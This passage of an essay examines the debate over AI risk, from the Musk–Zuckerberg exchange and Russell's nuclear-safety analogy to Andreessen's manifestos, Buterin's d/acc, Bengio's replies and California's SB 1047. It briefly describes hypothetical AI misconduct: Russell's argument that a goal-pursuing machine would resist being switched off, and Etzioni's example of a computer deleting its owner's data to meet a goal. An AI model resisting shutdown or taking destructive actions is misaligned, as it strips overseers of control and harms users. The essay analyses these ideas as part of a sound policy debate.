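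Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned that a paper by Facebook's researchers had won an award at a computer-vision conference. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) presented this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood AI well enough. By then the two men were arguing about each other's competence, which does not affect whether advanced AI would be dangerous or whether regulation would delay safer cars.

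Musk's manner probably had as much to do with the reaction as his opinions did. That year the Seattle radio station KUOW interviewed Etzioni and Tegmark together in *Terrified of a future where machines rule?* and presented both as experts who were more optimistic than Musk, even though Tegmark had defended Musk against ITIF's Luddite Award.

### The AI100 report and tribalism

Another defence of AI was that it would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University is a long-running project in which panels of researchers report on the state of the field. In its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel wrote that, unlike in the movies, "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or ...".

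Russell, who quotes the sentence, was astonished by it. To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and now they were saying it during a period of rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer. He wrote that the panel gave no arguments or evidence. In their earlier reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell had cited Lord Rutherford, the eminent nuclear physicist, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction.

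Russell attributed the panel's sentence to tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. In his account, researchers who feel that their field is under attack rush to deny whatever the attack seems to depend on. He found this odd for two reasons. Saying that superintelligent AI is possible is hardly an attack on the field, since its long-term goal is to build very intelligent machines. Researchers who deny the possibility are also predicting that their own field will fail, even though they mean to defend it.

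Russell's theory of tribalism would explain much about the label "anti-AI". If researchers hear "this could be dangerous" as "you should not be doing this", then a colleague who talks about danger will seem disloyal, whatever he has asked for. But Russell only suspects tribalism and gives no direct evidence of what the panel was thinking. The panel may have been trying to reassure a public that knew AI mostly from films, and "a race of superhuman robots" is a narrower idea than superhuman AI in general. Some researchers also believed what the panel wrote. In Etzioni's poll, which was anonymous and so put no one's reputation at risk, a quarter of the fellows who answered said that superintelligence would never arrive.

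Russell's diagnosis also awkwardly resembles Etzioni's account of fear, because both men explained an opponent's opinion by the opponent's psychology. Russell does at least answer the opinion too, and he offers tribalism only as a guess about why people held it.

### Nuclear engineers and electricity

Russell replied to the anti-AI charge in the same article, which he adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He called the accusation of Luddism "completely misdirected" and compared it to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs control. He answered the charge that people who mention risks are "against AI" by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

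An engineer who studies nuclear meltdowns does so because she wants the plant to run. People can talk about a technology's dangers and still want the technology, so Zuckerberg was wrong to infer that those who talk about AI's dangers are against AI. Russell went further and argued that the charge was "precisely backwards", for two reasons.

His first reason was that AI is dangerous only because it is useful. If it had no potential benefits, nobody would have a motive to develop it, and there would be no danger of reaching human-level AI. Anyone who fears superintelligence therefore already assumes that others see large benefits in it, but may not value those benefits themselves. Someone who thinks a technology will be enormously profitable for its makers and bad for everyone else might well oppose it.

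The second reason was that if people fail to control the risks, "there will be no benefits". This is true of future benefits if a catastrophe kills everyone, but it is too strong for lesser accidents, since an industry can survive a disaster. In Russell's own example, nuclear power, accidents reduced the benefits but did not end them. He wrote that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 had severely curtailed nuclear power. Italy abandoned it in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do the same. Between 1991 and 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

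The fall is large and the timing fits, but this doesn't prove that accidents caused all of it. Construction costs and electricity demand also affect how many reactors a country builds, and Russell doesn't separate these causes. The figure stops before Fukushima, so only the two earlier accidents can help explain it. A critic can also accept that nuclear power declined after Chernobyl but blame exaggerated fear more than the accident itself, which is roughly how the AI researcher Andrew Ng later used the example. Russell's argument doesn't depend on accidents having caused the whole decline, though. If Chernobyl delayed the industry's growth by even a few years, engineers who might have prevented it would have done more for nuclear power than anyone who told them to keep quiet.

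Russell used the same point against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that drawing attention to AI's risks was inappropriate because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of them. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people who point to possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so if everyone followed Pinker's advice, nobody would do the work Pinker was relying on.

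### Which positions the comparison covers

The safety engineer in this comparison may delay a reactor or demand changes to it, but she assumes that society will have reactors. Some AI safety advocates, however, do not accept that anyone should build the system in question.

The comparison fits technical research without adjustment, and research was most of what advocates were asking for at the time. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* reproduces a joke that Russell uses to close his chapter on the debate. The "skeptics" say that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but that a couple of bright people should start on the problem. The "believers" say that a couple of bright people should start on the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The comparison also fits rules and liability laws, because reactors operate under such rules.

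Russell's comparison with nuclear power still covers a temporary pause, provided that the pause could end. Operators keep a reactor shut until it has passed inspection, and an inspector who insists on this is not against nuclear power. Russell signed the request for a six-month pause in 2023. PauseAI's demand also fits the comparison if governments could write the safety rules it wants and developers could meet them, since otherwise the pause would amount to a ban.

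Russell's comparison does not cover people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence. They are closer to campaigners against nuclear power than to the engineers inside the plant. His wording is weak here, because a campaigner against nuclear power is not "against electricity" either and wants it from another source. Electricity is the benefit and nuclear power is the technology, so the fair question would be whether safety engineers are against nuclear power. They are not, so the reply to Zuckerberg still holds. But it no longer defends someone who wants nobody ever to build superintelligence, even if he is as happy with today's AI as the campaigner is with a wind farm. The comparison does not help at all to defend a group such as Stop AI, which calls AI safety an illusion.

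Russell's position in 2019 was more radical than that of an engineer who maintains a working nuclear plant. He argued that the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, could be catastrophic if it succeeded, because people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. He wanted to replace that model and rebuild the foundations of the field. This was like telling the nuclear industry that its basic reactor design was unsafe. An engineer can say that and still favour nuclear power. Critics who called Russell anti-AI were wrong about his attitude, but they could reasonably have said that he wanted to change nearly everything about how AI works.

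### The case that the risk was remote or misconceived

The sceptics had better arguments than the label, some of them about timing. Toby Walsh, who had announced the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons with Russell, told Discover that Musk's remarks were alarmist. He had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least fifty more years. He thought the researchers already working on safeguards would have found them by then, and that governments should start regulating the "stupid AI" of the day, such as biased algorithms and killer robots. In the same article Martin Ford, who writes about automation and jobs, called Musk's fears "legitimate" but put the danger at least 30 to 50 years away. He opposed immediate restrictions because of competition with China. Neither man suggested that Musk disliked AI.

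Ng made the point about timing by comparing such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell made this argument even though he expected superintelligent AI later than many of his opponents did. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes his estimate as about eighty years, more conservative than the typical researcher's, although he warned that a breakthrough could bring it suddenly. The asteroid comparison is a good answer to anyone who would do nothing, but it is less effective against Walsh, who knew that people were already working on the problem and thought that was enough.

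Other sceptics said that belief in the danger rested on a confusion. In his lecture Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go, could not decide to play a different game, while a computer virus spreads by itself and has no intelligence. Yann LeCun argued similarly that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that a machine needs no such instinct. If it has a goal and is capable enough to plan, it will resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. This central disagreement was about how machines with goals would behave, and the researchers' attitudes to AI did not determine who was right.

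Etzioni and Russell were closer on one part of the dispute than their articles suggest. Etzioni told his audience to imagine asking a computer to reduce the load on its hard drive, then learning that it had deleted years of data and every copy of a funding proposal. The machine obeys and does great harm because it lacks the common sense to know what its owner meant. This is a small version of the failure that Russell feared. Etzioni argued that the problem would keep machines limited for a long time, while Russell warned that it would become deadly if they stopped being limited.

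Many critics also called talk of extinction a distraction. Etzioni thought it drew attention away from jobs and weapons. Much later, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) set out this argument as a set of premises, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The paper found no evidence that such talk had caused the hype, and suggested that ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Risto Uuk works for Tegmark's institute, so the paper is not a disinterested source. But its premises fairly summarize what critics had said in the press. They all concern the effects of the discussion, and none requires that the people who started it be against AI.

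The argument that superintelligence is far off has weakened the most. Etzioni supported it in 2016 by saying that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it. Language models now do this routinely, although their progress does not by itself show that people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

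## Marc Andreessen, accelerationism and the word "doomer"

In 2016 Etzioni could claim that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. That became much harder on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran three of the leading AI companies. The signatories of the pause letter two months earlier had asked laboratories to pause some of their work, but the new statement contained no such request, so the head of an AI company could sign it and keep building AI.

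"Luddite" was a poor description of people who had built the technology. Their critics increasingly called them "doomers" or "decels", and some of those critics called themselves "e/acc".

"Doomer" is the oldest of these words. In the 2000s some people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society called themselves doomers, and from about 2018 the doomer was also a character in internet cartoons, a despondent young man in a black cap. It is unclear who first applied the word to AI, but Andreessen (2023) used it without explanation in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He also linked to an article about "the original AI doomer", Norbert Wiener, by Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. Russell and Tegmark had cited Wiener against ITIF as one of the scientists who saw the problem early.

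"E/acc" is short for "effective accelerationism". The term appeared on Twitter in 2022 as a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Its founders used the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The older word "accelerationism" is associated with Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process that was escaping human control, and welcomed it. According to an early statement of its principles, e/acc had no particular allegiance to biological life as the basis of intelligence. Investors who adopted the label seldom went that far. Andreessen and Garry Tan both added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles, but Andreessen expected machines to serve people rather than replace them.

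"Decel" was the accelerationists' word for everyone who wanted to go slower, and it ends like "incel". The word was familiar enough by the autumn of 2023 that 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* predicted its writer would be called a decel just for disagreeing with Andreessen.

"Doomer" literally refers to someone with a gloomy forecast about AI, and "decel" to someone who wants slower progress. Neither view requires opposing AI. Amodei could hold a gloomy forecast while running an AI company, and someone who wants to reach advanced AI two years later still wants to reach it. In practice, accelerationists used both words for the same people, as if anyone who expected danger also wanted to stop AI development.

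### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week after the extinction statement. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). He expected AI to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a capable collaborator, and he called its development "a moral obligation".

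Andreessen divided the people demanding AI rules into two groups, using a theory the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Yandle's example was the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because they could sell illegally without competition. Andreessen moved the story to Prohibition in the 1920s. In his version, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe it is dangerous ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the law protected them from startups and open-source software.

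According to Andreessen, the sincere believers (his "Baptists") create the demand for a law and the large companies get the law they want, "even when the Baptists are right". His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. That doesn't prove the Act made them grow, but large firms do often shape the rules that govern them. Andreessen could also have cited Altman, who told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than a startup.

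This is a reasonable argument for looking closely at who benefits from a proposed law. It gives no reason to think the danger is imaginary, and Andreessen accepted that he still had to consider the arguments on their merits. But he also applied "bootlegger" so broadly that it covered nearly anyone with relevant knowledge. He wrote that people who take a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers, and that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". The nuclear safety engineers in Russell's comparison are also paid, and nobody concludes from this that meltdowns are fictional.

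As one example of such payment, Andreessen linked to a Stanford University report on AI's progress and risks. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed the link and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits as well as some causes for concern. He called Andreessen's description "a plain old lie". If Jacobs summarised the report correctly, the description was false, because people who find many benefits in AI are not attacking it.

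Andreessen argued that AI will no more decide to kill anyone than a toaster will, because it is "math – code – computers", not a living thing that evolution has given a will to survive. Jacobs thought he was cheating, since the same essay promises tutors with infinite compassion and patience. Andreessen could reply that he meant only that the machine would behave compassionately. But the warnings are only about behaviour, and a machine that can behave compassionately without being alive could also behave destructively.

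Andreessen also objected that the warnings were unscientific because no test could falsify them. The objection has some merit, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but it also applies to his own forecast that AI will save the world.

He then offered three explanations for belief in the danger. Some scientists, he said, warn about their work to boast about it. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Others, he said, do it for the money. The rest belong to an apocalyptic cult, which he compared with the Manson Family and linked to Sam Bankman-Fried, a disgraced cryptocurrency executive and donor. As evidence of extremism he mentioned airstrikes on data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written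 in Time that governments should be willing to use them to enforce a treaty against advanced AI. Jacobs objected that Yudkowsky was hardly typical, and signing the statement of 30 May did not mean endorsing airstrikes.

The full text on the website of Andreessen's firm, a16z, covers five dangers, and he dismisses four of them: extinction, harmful content, mass unemployment and inequality. For most of these four, he calls the people who fear them "doomers", as in "automation-kills-jobs doomers". *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) takes its headline from the section on hate speech and misinformation, which doesn't concern extinction.

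But Andreessen accepted the fifth danger, writing that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposed countering this with existing criminal law and AI systems that defend against attacks. His essay is therefore a counterexample to the claim that anyone who speaks of AI's risks is arguing against its benefits.

### The enemies of techno-optimism

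*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, went much further. Andreessen wrote that society had suffered a six-decade "demoralization campaign" "against technology and against life". The names he listed for it begin with "existential risk" and include sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and de-growth, the idea that rich economies should shrink. He traced many of these ideas to Communism.

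This is the association claim on a very large scale. It oddly describes the fear that everyone will die as a campaign against life, and it groups together people who want opposite things. Supporters of de-growth want less production. Bostrom, who made existential risk a subject of academic study, worries about it largely because extinction would cost humanity a vast future in space. Andreessen wants 50 billion people on Earth and settlements on other planets, so on growth he is much closer to Bostrom than either is to the de-growth movement.

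Andreessen wrote that his enemies were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but later in the same section he described the people who hold those ideas as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. He did not name any safety advocate who fitted the description.

Andreessen's best historical example was nuclear power. He said the precautionary principle had been invented to stop it and called the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, in which air pollution was a central concern. But when a country builds coal plants because it fears reactors, people die from the air pollution, which supports his broader point that safety measures can kill.

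A 404 Media writer who professed to be a fan of technology said that Andreessen was fighting a straw man in his manifesto. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), most of the text set out his faith in technology and his dislike of regulation, and he went too far only near the end.

### What the cost-of-delay argument needs

Andreessen's argument about delay takes up only two sentences. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he wrote, and to let people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder". As examples of deaths that AI could prevent he gave car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. This is an effect claim, and written out in full it needs four premises:

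1. AI will prevent many deaths that nothing else would prevent as soon.
2. The rule or pause in question will delay that AI.
3. The delay will cost more lives than it saves.
4. Whoever causes such a delay is as guilty as a murderer.

Most safety advocates would accept the first premise, at least as a hope. The second depends on the proposal. A rule for the largest general-purpose models might not delay a program that reads medical scans, and Andreessen ignores this difference when he writes "any." He did not defend the third premise in the manifesto, perhaps because he had concluded in June that AI could not turn on humanity. If the chance of catastrophe is zero, slowing down to avoid it has only disadvantages.

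If the chance is above zero, testing the third premise requires figures. The ones here are invented. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and a safety rule delays it by two years. The delay then leads to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. Whether the rule saves lives on balance depends on how much the delay changes that chance.

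| Chance of catastrophe after the delay | Expected deaths avoided by lower risk | Deaths caused by waiting | Net result of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, because researchers use the time well | 40 million | 20 million | 20 million lives saved |
| 0.9%, because they learn little | 8 million | 20 million | 12 million lives lost |
| 1.2%, because a less careful rival gets there first | −16 million | 20 million | 36 million lives lost |

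The delay saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, since 0.25 percent of 8 billion is 20 million. So even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a delay that leads to millions of deaths. But the delay has to reduce that chance, which safety advocates sometimes fail to mention. An accelerationist who accepts that the danger is real can still oppose a pause by arguing that nobody would learn much during it or that China would use the time to get ahead.

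Nobody knows these figures, and the result depends heavily on all of them. The table also counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would favour caution far more strongly, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a two-year delay would not. Many people reject that way of counting, or refuse to trade certain deaths against a speculative risk.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Murder requires an intention to kill, and a person who delays AI because she thinks it may kill everyone intends the opposite. She may be making a terrible mistake, but drug regulators face the same choice whenever they ask for another trial. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker provided more evidence, which spared many American children severe birth defects.

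### Altman's dismissal and Buterin's reply

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many accelerationists blamed decels. They had some grounds for suspicion, since two of the directors had ties to effective altruism and the board soon appointed as interim chief executive Emmett Shear, who had said in September that he favoured slowing AI down. But Shear wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety therefore played some part, but her complaint was about his honesty rather than OpenAI's speed.

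Altman returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Some accelerationists celebrated, even though he had signed the extinction statement six months earlier.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" later that month. In his opening, which is included in a Chinese translation at BlockBeats, he presented the essay as a response to the manifesto and mentioned the quarrel at OpenAI. He thanked reviewers from both sides, including Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

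Buterin conceded a great deal to Andreessen. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes him as writing that the costs of "even a decade of delay are incredibly high" and that arguments for slowing technology made him very uneasy. He noted that fears about overpopulation had inspired forced sterilisations in India. But he regarded AI as an exception because it was "a new type of mind" that might overtake human intelligence, and he thought most earlier inventions were a poor guide to that. He took the risk of extinction seriously, though he called it a speculative hypothesis. He also feared that AI would let a few hundred people, or a company board of five, rule a whole country.

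Buterin proposed speeding up some technologies more than others, and called this "d/acc", where the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argued that societies should favour inventions that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and avoid solutions that give a small group great power and rely on it to behave well. The preference for defensive inventions resembles Andreessen's own plan to use AI for defence but, unlike Andreessen, Buterin thought the market would not choose the right technologies without help.

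Nielsen, a scientist who shared much of this view, noted that Buterin did not say what help the market needed. He was also uneasy about slowing technology, but added that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, as people did with asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Another difficulty is that some AI systems are useful for both attack and defence, as when a model that helps design vaccines may also help design a pathogen.

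According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down both praised Buterin's essay. The charity's interviewer thought it might be the only text that both Andreessen and an account called "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes" had shared with approval. Coinlive reports that Buterin went further in January 2025, proposing legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through computer hardware. He meant the pause for emergencies in which liability was not enough, but carrying out his plan would still be murder by the standard of Andreessen's manifesto.

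### Bengio on the accelerationists' bet

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio gave a more direct answer to the argument that delaying AI sacrifices its benefits. He accepted that slowing AI could mean giving up extraordinary growth, but insisted on counting the risks too. If faster research doubled life expectancy but exposed everyone to a risk of death or of losing their freedom, he wrote, the bet would not be worth much. He preferred to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and work on methods of control in the meantime.

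That reply assumes that the risk is large enough to matter, and Bengio gave two reasons for thinking so. The first is that nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a machine smarter than people will behave as its developers intend. The second is a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent, which is much too high to dismiss. At 5 percent, a two-year delay in the invented calculation above would break even if it removed one-twentieth of the risk. Bengio admitted that such estimates are only informed intuition and should not settle policy on their own.

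Bengio also answered the comparison with a toaster, though without mentioning it. Like Russell, he argued that a machine can be dangerous without consciousness or evolved instincts, and he added that researchers already build systems that pursue goals. Andreessen had said that only a totalitarian world government could stop AI, because anyone can copy the code. Bengio replied that training the most advanced systems requires special chips that very few companies can make, so governments could monitor the chips. He conceded that this would fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train AI.

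Bengio was less careful about motives, writing that accelerationist arguments often come from "extremely rich individuals and corporate tech lobbies" that want short-term profit. Andreessen does have an interest, since his firm profits when AI companies grow. The firm has since helped to fund a super PAC, a campaign fund that can accept unlimited donations, to oppose politicians who favour strict AI rules. But his interest doesn't refute the argument that delaying AI does harm, just as a researcher's grant doesn't refute a warning. Bengio's point about weighing both sides does refute at least the manifesto's version of the argument, in which any slowing of AI is a net loss of life.

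### The charge that doomers promote AI

Other critics thought the doomers' talk of extinction made AI look far more powerful than it was. Two of them were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had left Google after a dispute over a paper she and Bender co-wrote. In March 2023 they and two co-authors criticised the pause letter for "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted attention for harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of biased and false text. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna group doomers with AI's boosters, because both expect the machines to become overwhelmingly powerful.

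The doomers fear that AI will work too well, so when a chief executive says that his company's technology could threaten humanity, an investor may conclude that it will be worth a fortune, and a senator may ask the executive for advice on regulating it. An airline does not sell tickets by warning that its planes may crash, because a crash is a failure of the product. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, and all went on raising or spending billions to build AI.

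The charge doesn't fit other signatories well. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio was a university professor, so neither had an obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's products. Bengio says people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it took attention from present harms. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of campaigns against child labour, and that critics worried about catastrophe and critics worried about present harms both want governments to regulate AI.

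It is hard to accuse the same person of being an enemy of AI and of promoting it, because an enemy wants less AI and a promoter wants more. Andreessen came close to combining the two charges in June 2023, when he said that AI builders who warn of its dangers were boasting and that other believers in those dangers wanted a ban. He could be consistent only by applying the charges to different people. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted to stop advanced AI, while Altman wanted to build it.

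A critic could also say that a safety advocate means to oppose AI but ends up promoting it. This is possible, since fear of AI helped bring about OpenAI and Anthropic. But the critic must then either drop the complaint that the advocate's warnings slow AI down or show that they slow it in one way and speed it up in another. Warnings might, for example, bring in both more investors and more rules. Neither Andreessen nor Bender and Gebru measured the total effect.

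Andreessen was right that delay has drawbacks and that large companies can profit from regulation. Bender and Gebru were right that executives can gain from describing their products as dangerous. All three think that today's language models are software without a mind or will of its own, but Andreessen concludes that society should build AI as fast as it can, while Bender and Gebru conclude that companies are overselling it. In a16z's text of the June essay, he calls anyone who shares their concerns about hate speech, misinformation or algorithmic bias another "kind of doomer".

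## California's SB 1047 and the campaign against Alex Bores

In 2024 Andreessen's firm fought Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced that February to make the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Wiener later likened the quarrel to the gang war in *West Side Story* and told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". Two years later, a political group that the firm helped finance spent millions of dollars to keep Alex Bores, the author of a similar law in New York, out of Congress.

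### What SB 1047 required

As passed by both chambers in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

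A developer above these thresholds had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse before training began, and be able to shut it down
- write a safety protocol and publish it, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details
- test before release whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one
- withhold the model if the risk of such a harm was still unreasonable
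- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

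If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just passed the $100 million threshold, the penalty for a first violation could reach about $10 million, on top of any damages.

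SB 1047 opens with findings that AI could bring "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". It also includes a plan for a public computing cluster to support AI research, subject to funding from the legislature. A senator who wanted less AI would have had little reason to include either.

### Open models, liability and startups

Many opponents objected to the bill's effect on open models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and change. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, argued in a letter that developers could not accept legal responsibility for what strangers did with a published model. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar argument in an August letter that House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that small companies have advanced models to work with because bigger companies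 make them available, and she expected the bigger companies to stop if the law held them liable. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled pictures, ImageNet, helped to start the boom in neural networks, wrote in Fortune that university researchers would suffer as well. (Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup.)

Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he strongly supported open models. He said he had never intended to require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and had amended the bill to make this clear. This addresses the concern about a compulsory "kill switch" but not the one about liability. Under the final text, the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent copies modified by other people from causing critical harm. Because a company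 cannot supervise a model it has given away, the liability objection was serious, and people could raise it without assuming anything about Wiener's attitude to AI.

The two sides also disagreed about who would have to comply. Y Combinator, Garry Tan's startup incubator, organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The incubator's head of public policy called it the voice of "Little Tech", Politico reported in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups, because only large laboratories spent $100 million on training a model. He added that no model then publicly available had needed 10²⁶ operations.

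Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed this in a letter of 2 August, saying that investors had given several of its startups well over $100 million for training. The firm also warned that thresholds quickly become outdated, pointing out that the limits the United States placed on exports of "supercomputers" in the 1990s would now apply to a smartphone.

The smartphone comparison leaves out the price threshold. The bill would have covered a model only if it passed both the computing threshold and the price threshold, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the law. The firm was right that the clause on fine-tuning had no price threshold when it wrote, and the legislature later added one of $10 million. A startup that could spend $100 million on a single model would still have had to comply, but it is hard to call such a company little.

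Lofgren also complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks instead of harms that Californians already faced, much as Etzioni and Walsh had complained about talk of superintelligence. House Science Committee Democrats also published a letter to the Speaker of the state Assembly in which members of Congress argued that openness helps competition by giving small firms access to markets. Andreessen Horowitz added legal objections, arguing that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, that its definition of AI was vague, and that existing law already prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

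Some of the objections were mistaken. The members of Congress said developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. They were right on the second point, since the bill only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

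### The claim that the bill would harm innovation

In their letters, these critics made the effect claim and generally credited Wiener with good intentions. Andreessen Horowitz described his wish to protect Californians as "a laudable goal". The companies that signed Y Combinator's letter feared the bill could "inadvertently" do damage, and Li called the bill well-meaning.

The claim about the bill's effects was plausible, because audits and lawyers cost money and small companies have less of it. But Andreessen Horowitz did not estimate how long any delay would be. It cited Apple and Meta, which were withholding AI features from the European Union, as evidence that companies would leave or hold back products. Apple's difficulty was with a European competition law, which has little in common with safety tests for the largest models. In reply to the general argument, Wiener said that people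 had made the same claim about California's privacy law, and that San Francisco had remained the centre of the industry. He told Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and public safety were "complementary".

The campaign aimed at the public was much harsher than the letters. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andreessen wrote on Twitter in March that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Hays (2024) recalled in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* that he had earlier called AI's safety critics "a cult". Pirate Wires (2024), in a round-up of the opposition, cited critics who called the bill's wording "strategically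 ambiguous", implying that the vagueness was deliberate. Some opponents wrote online that the bill would intentionally destroy startups. These people were accusing the bill's backers of a hostility to AI that nothing in the bill's text supports.

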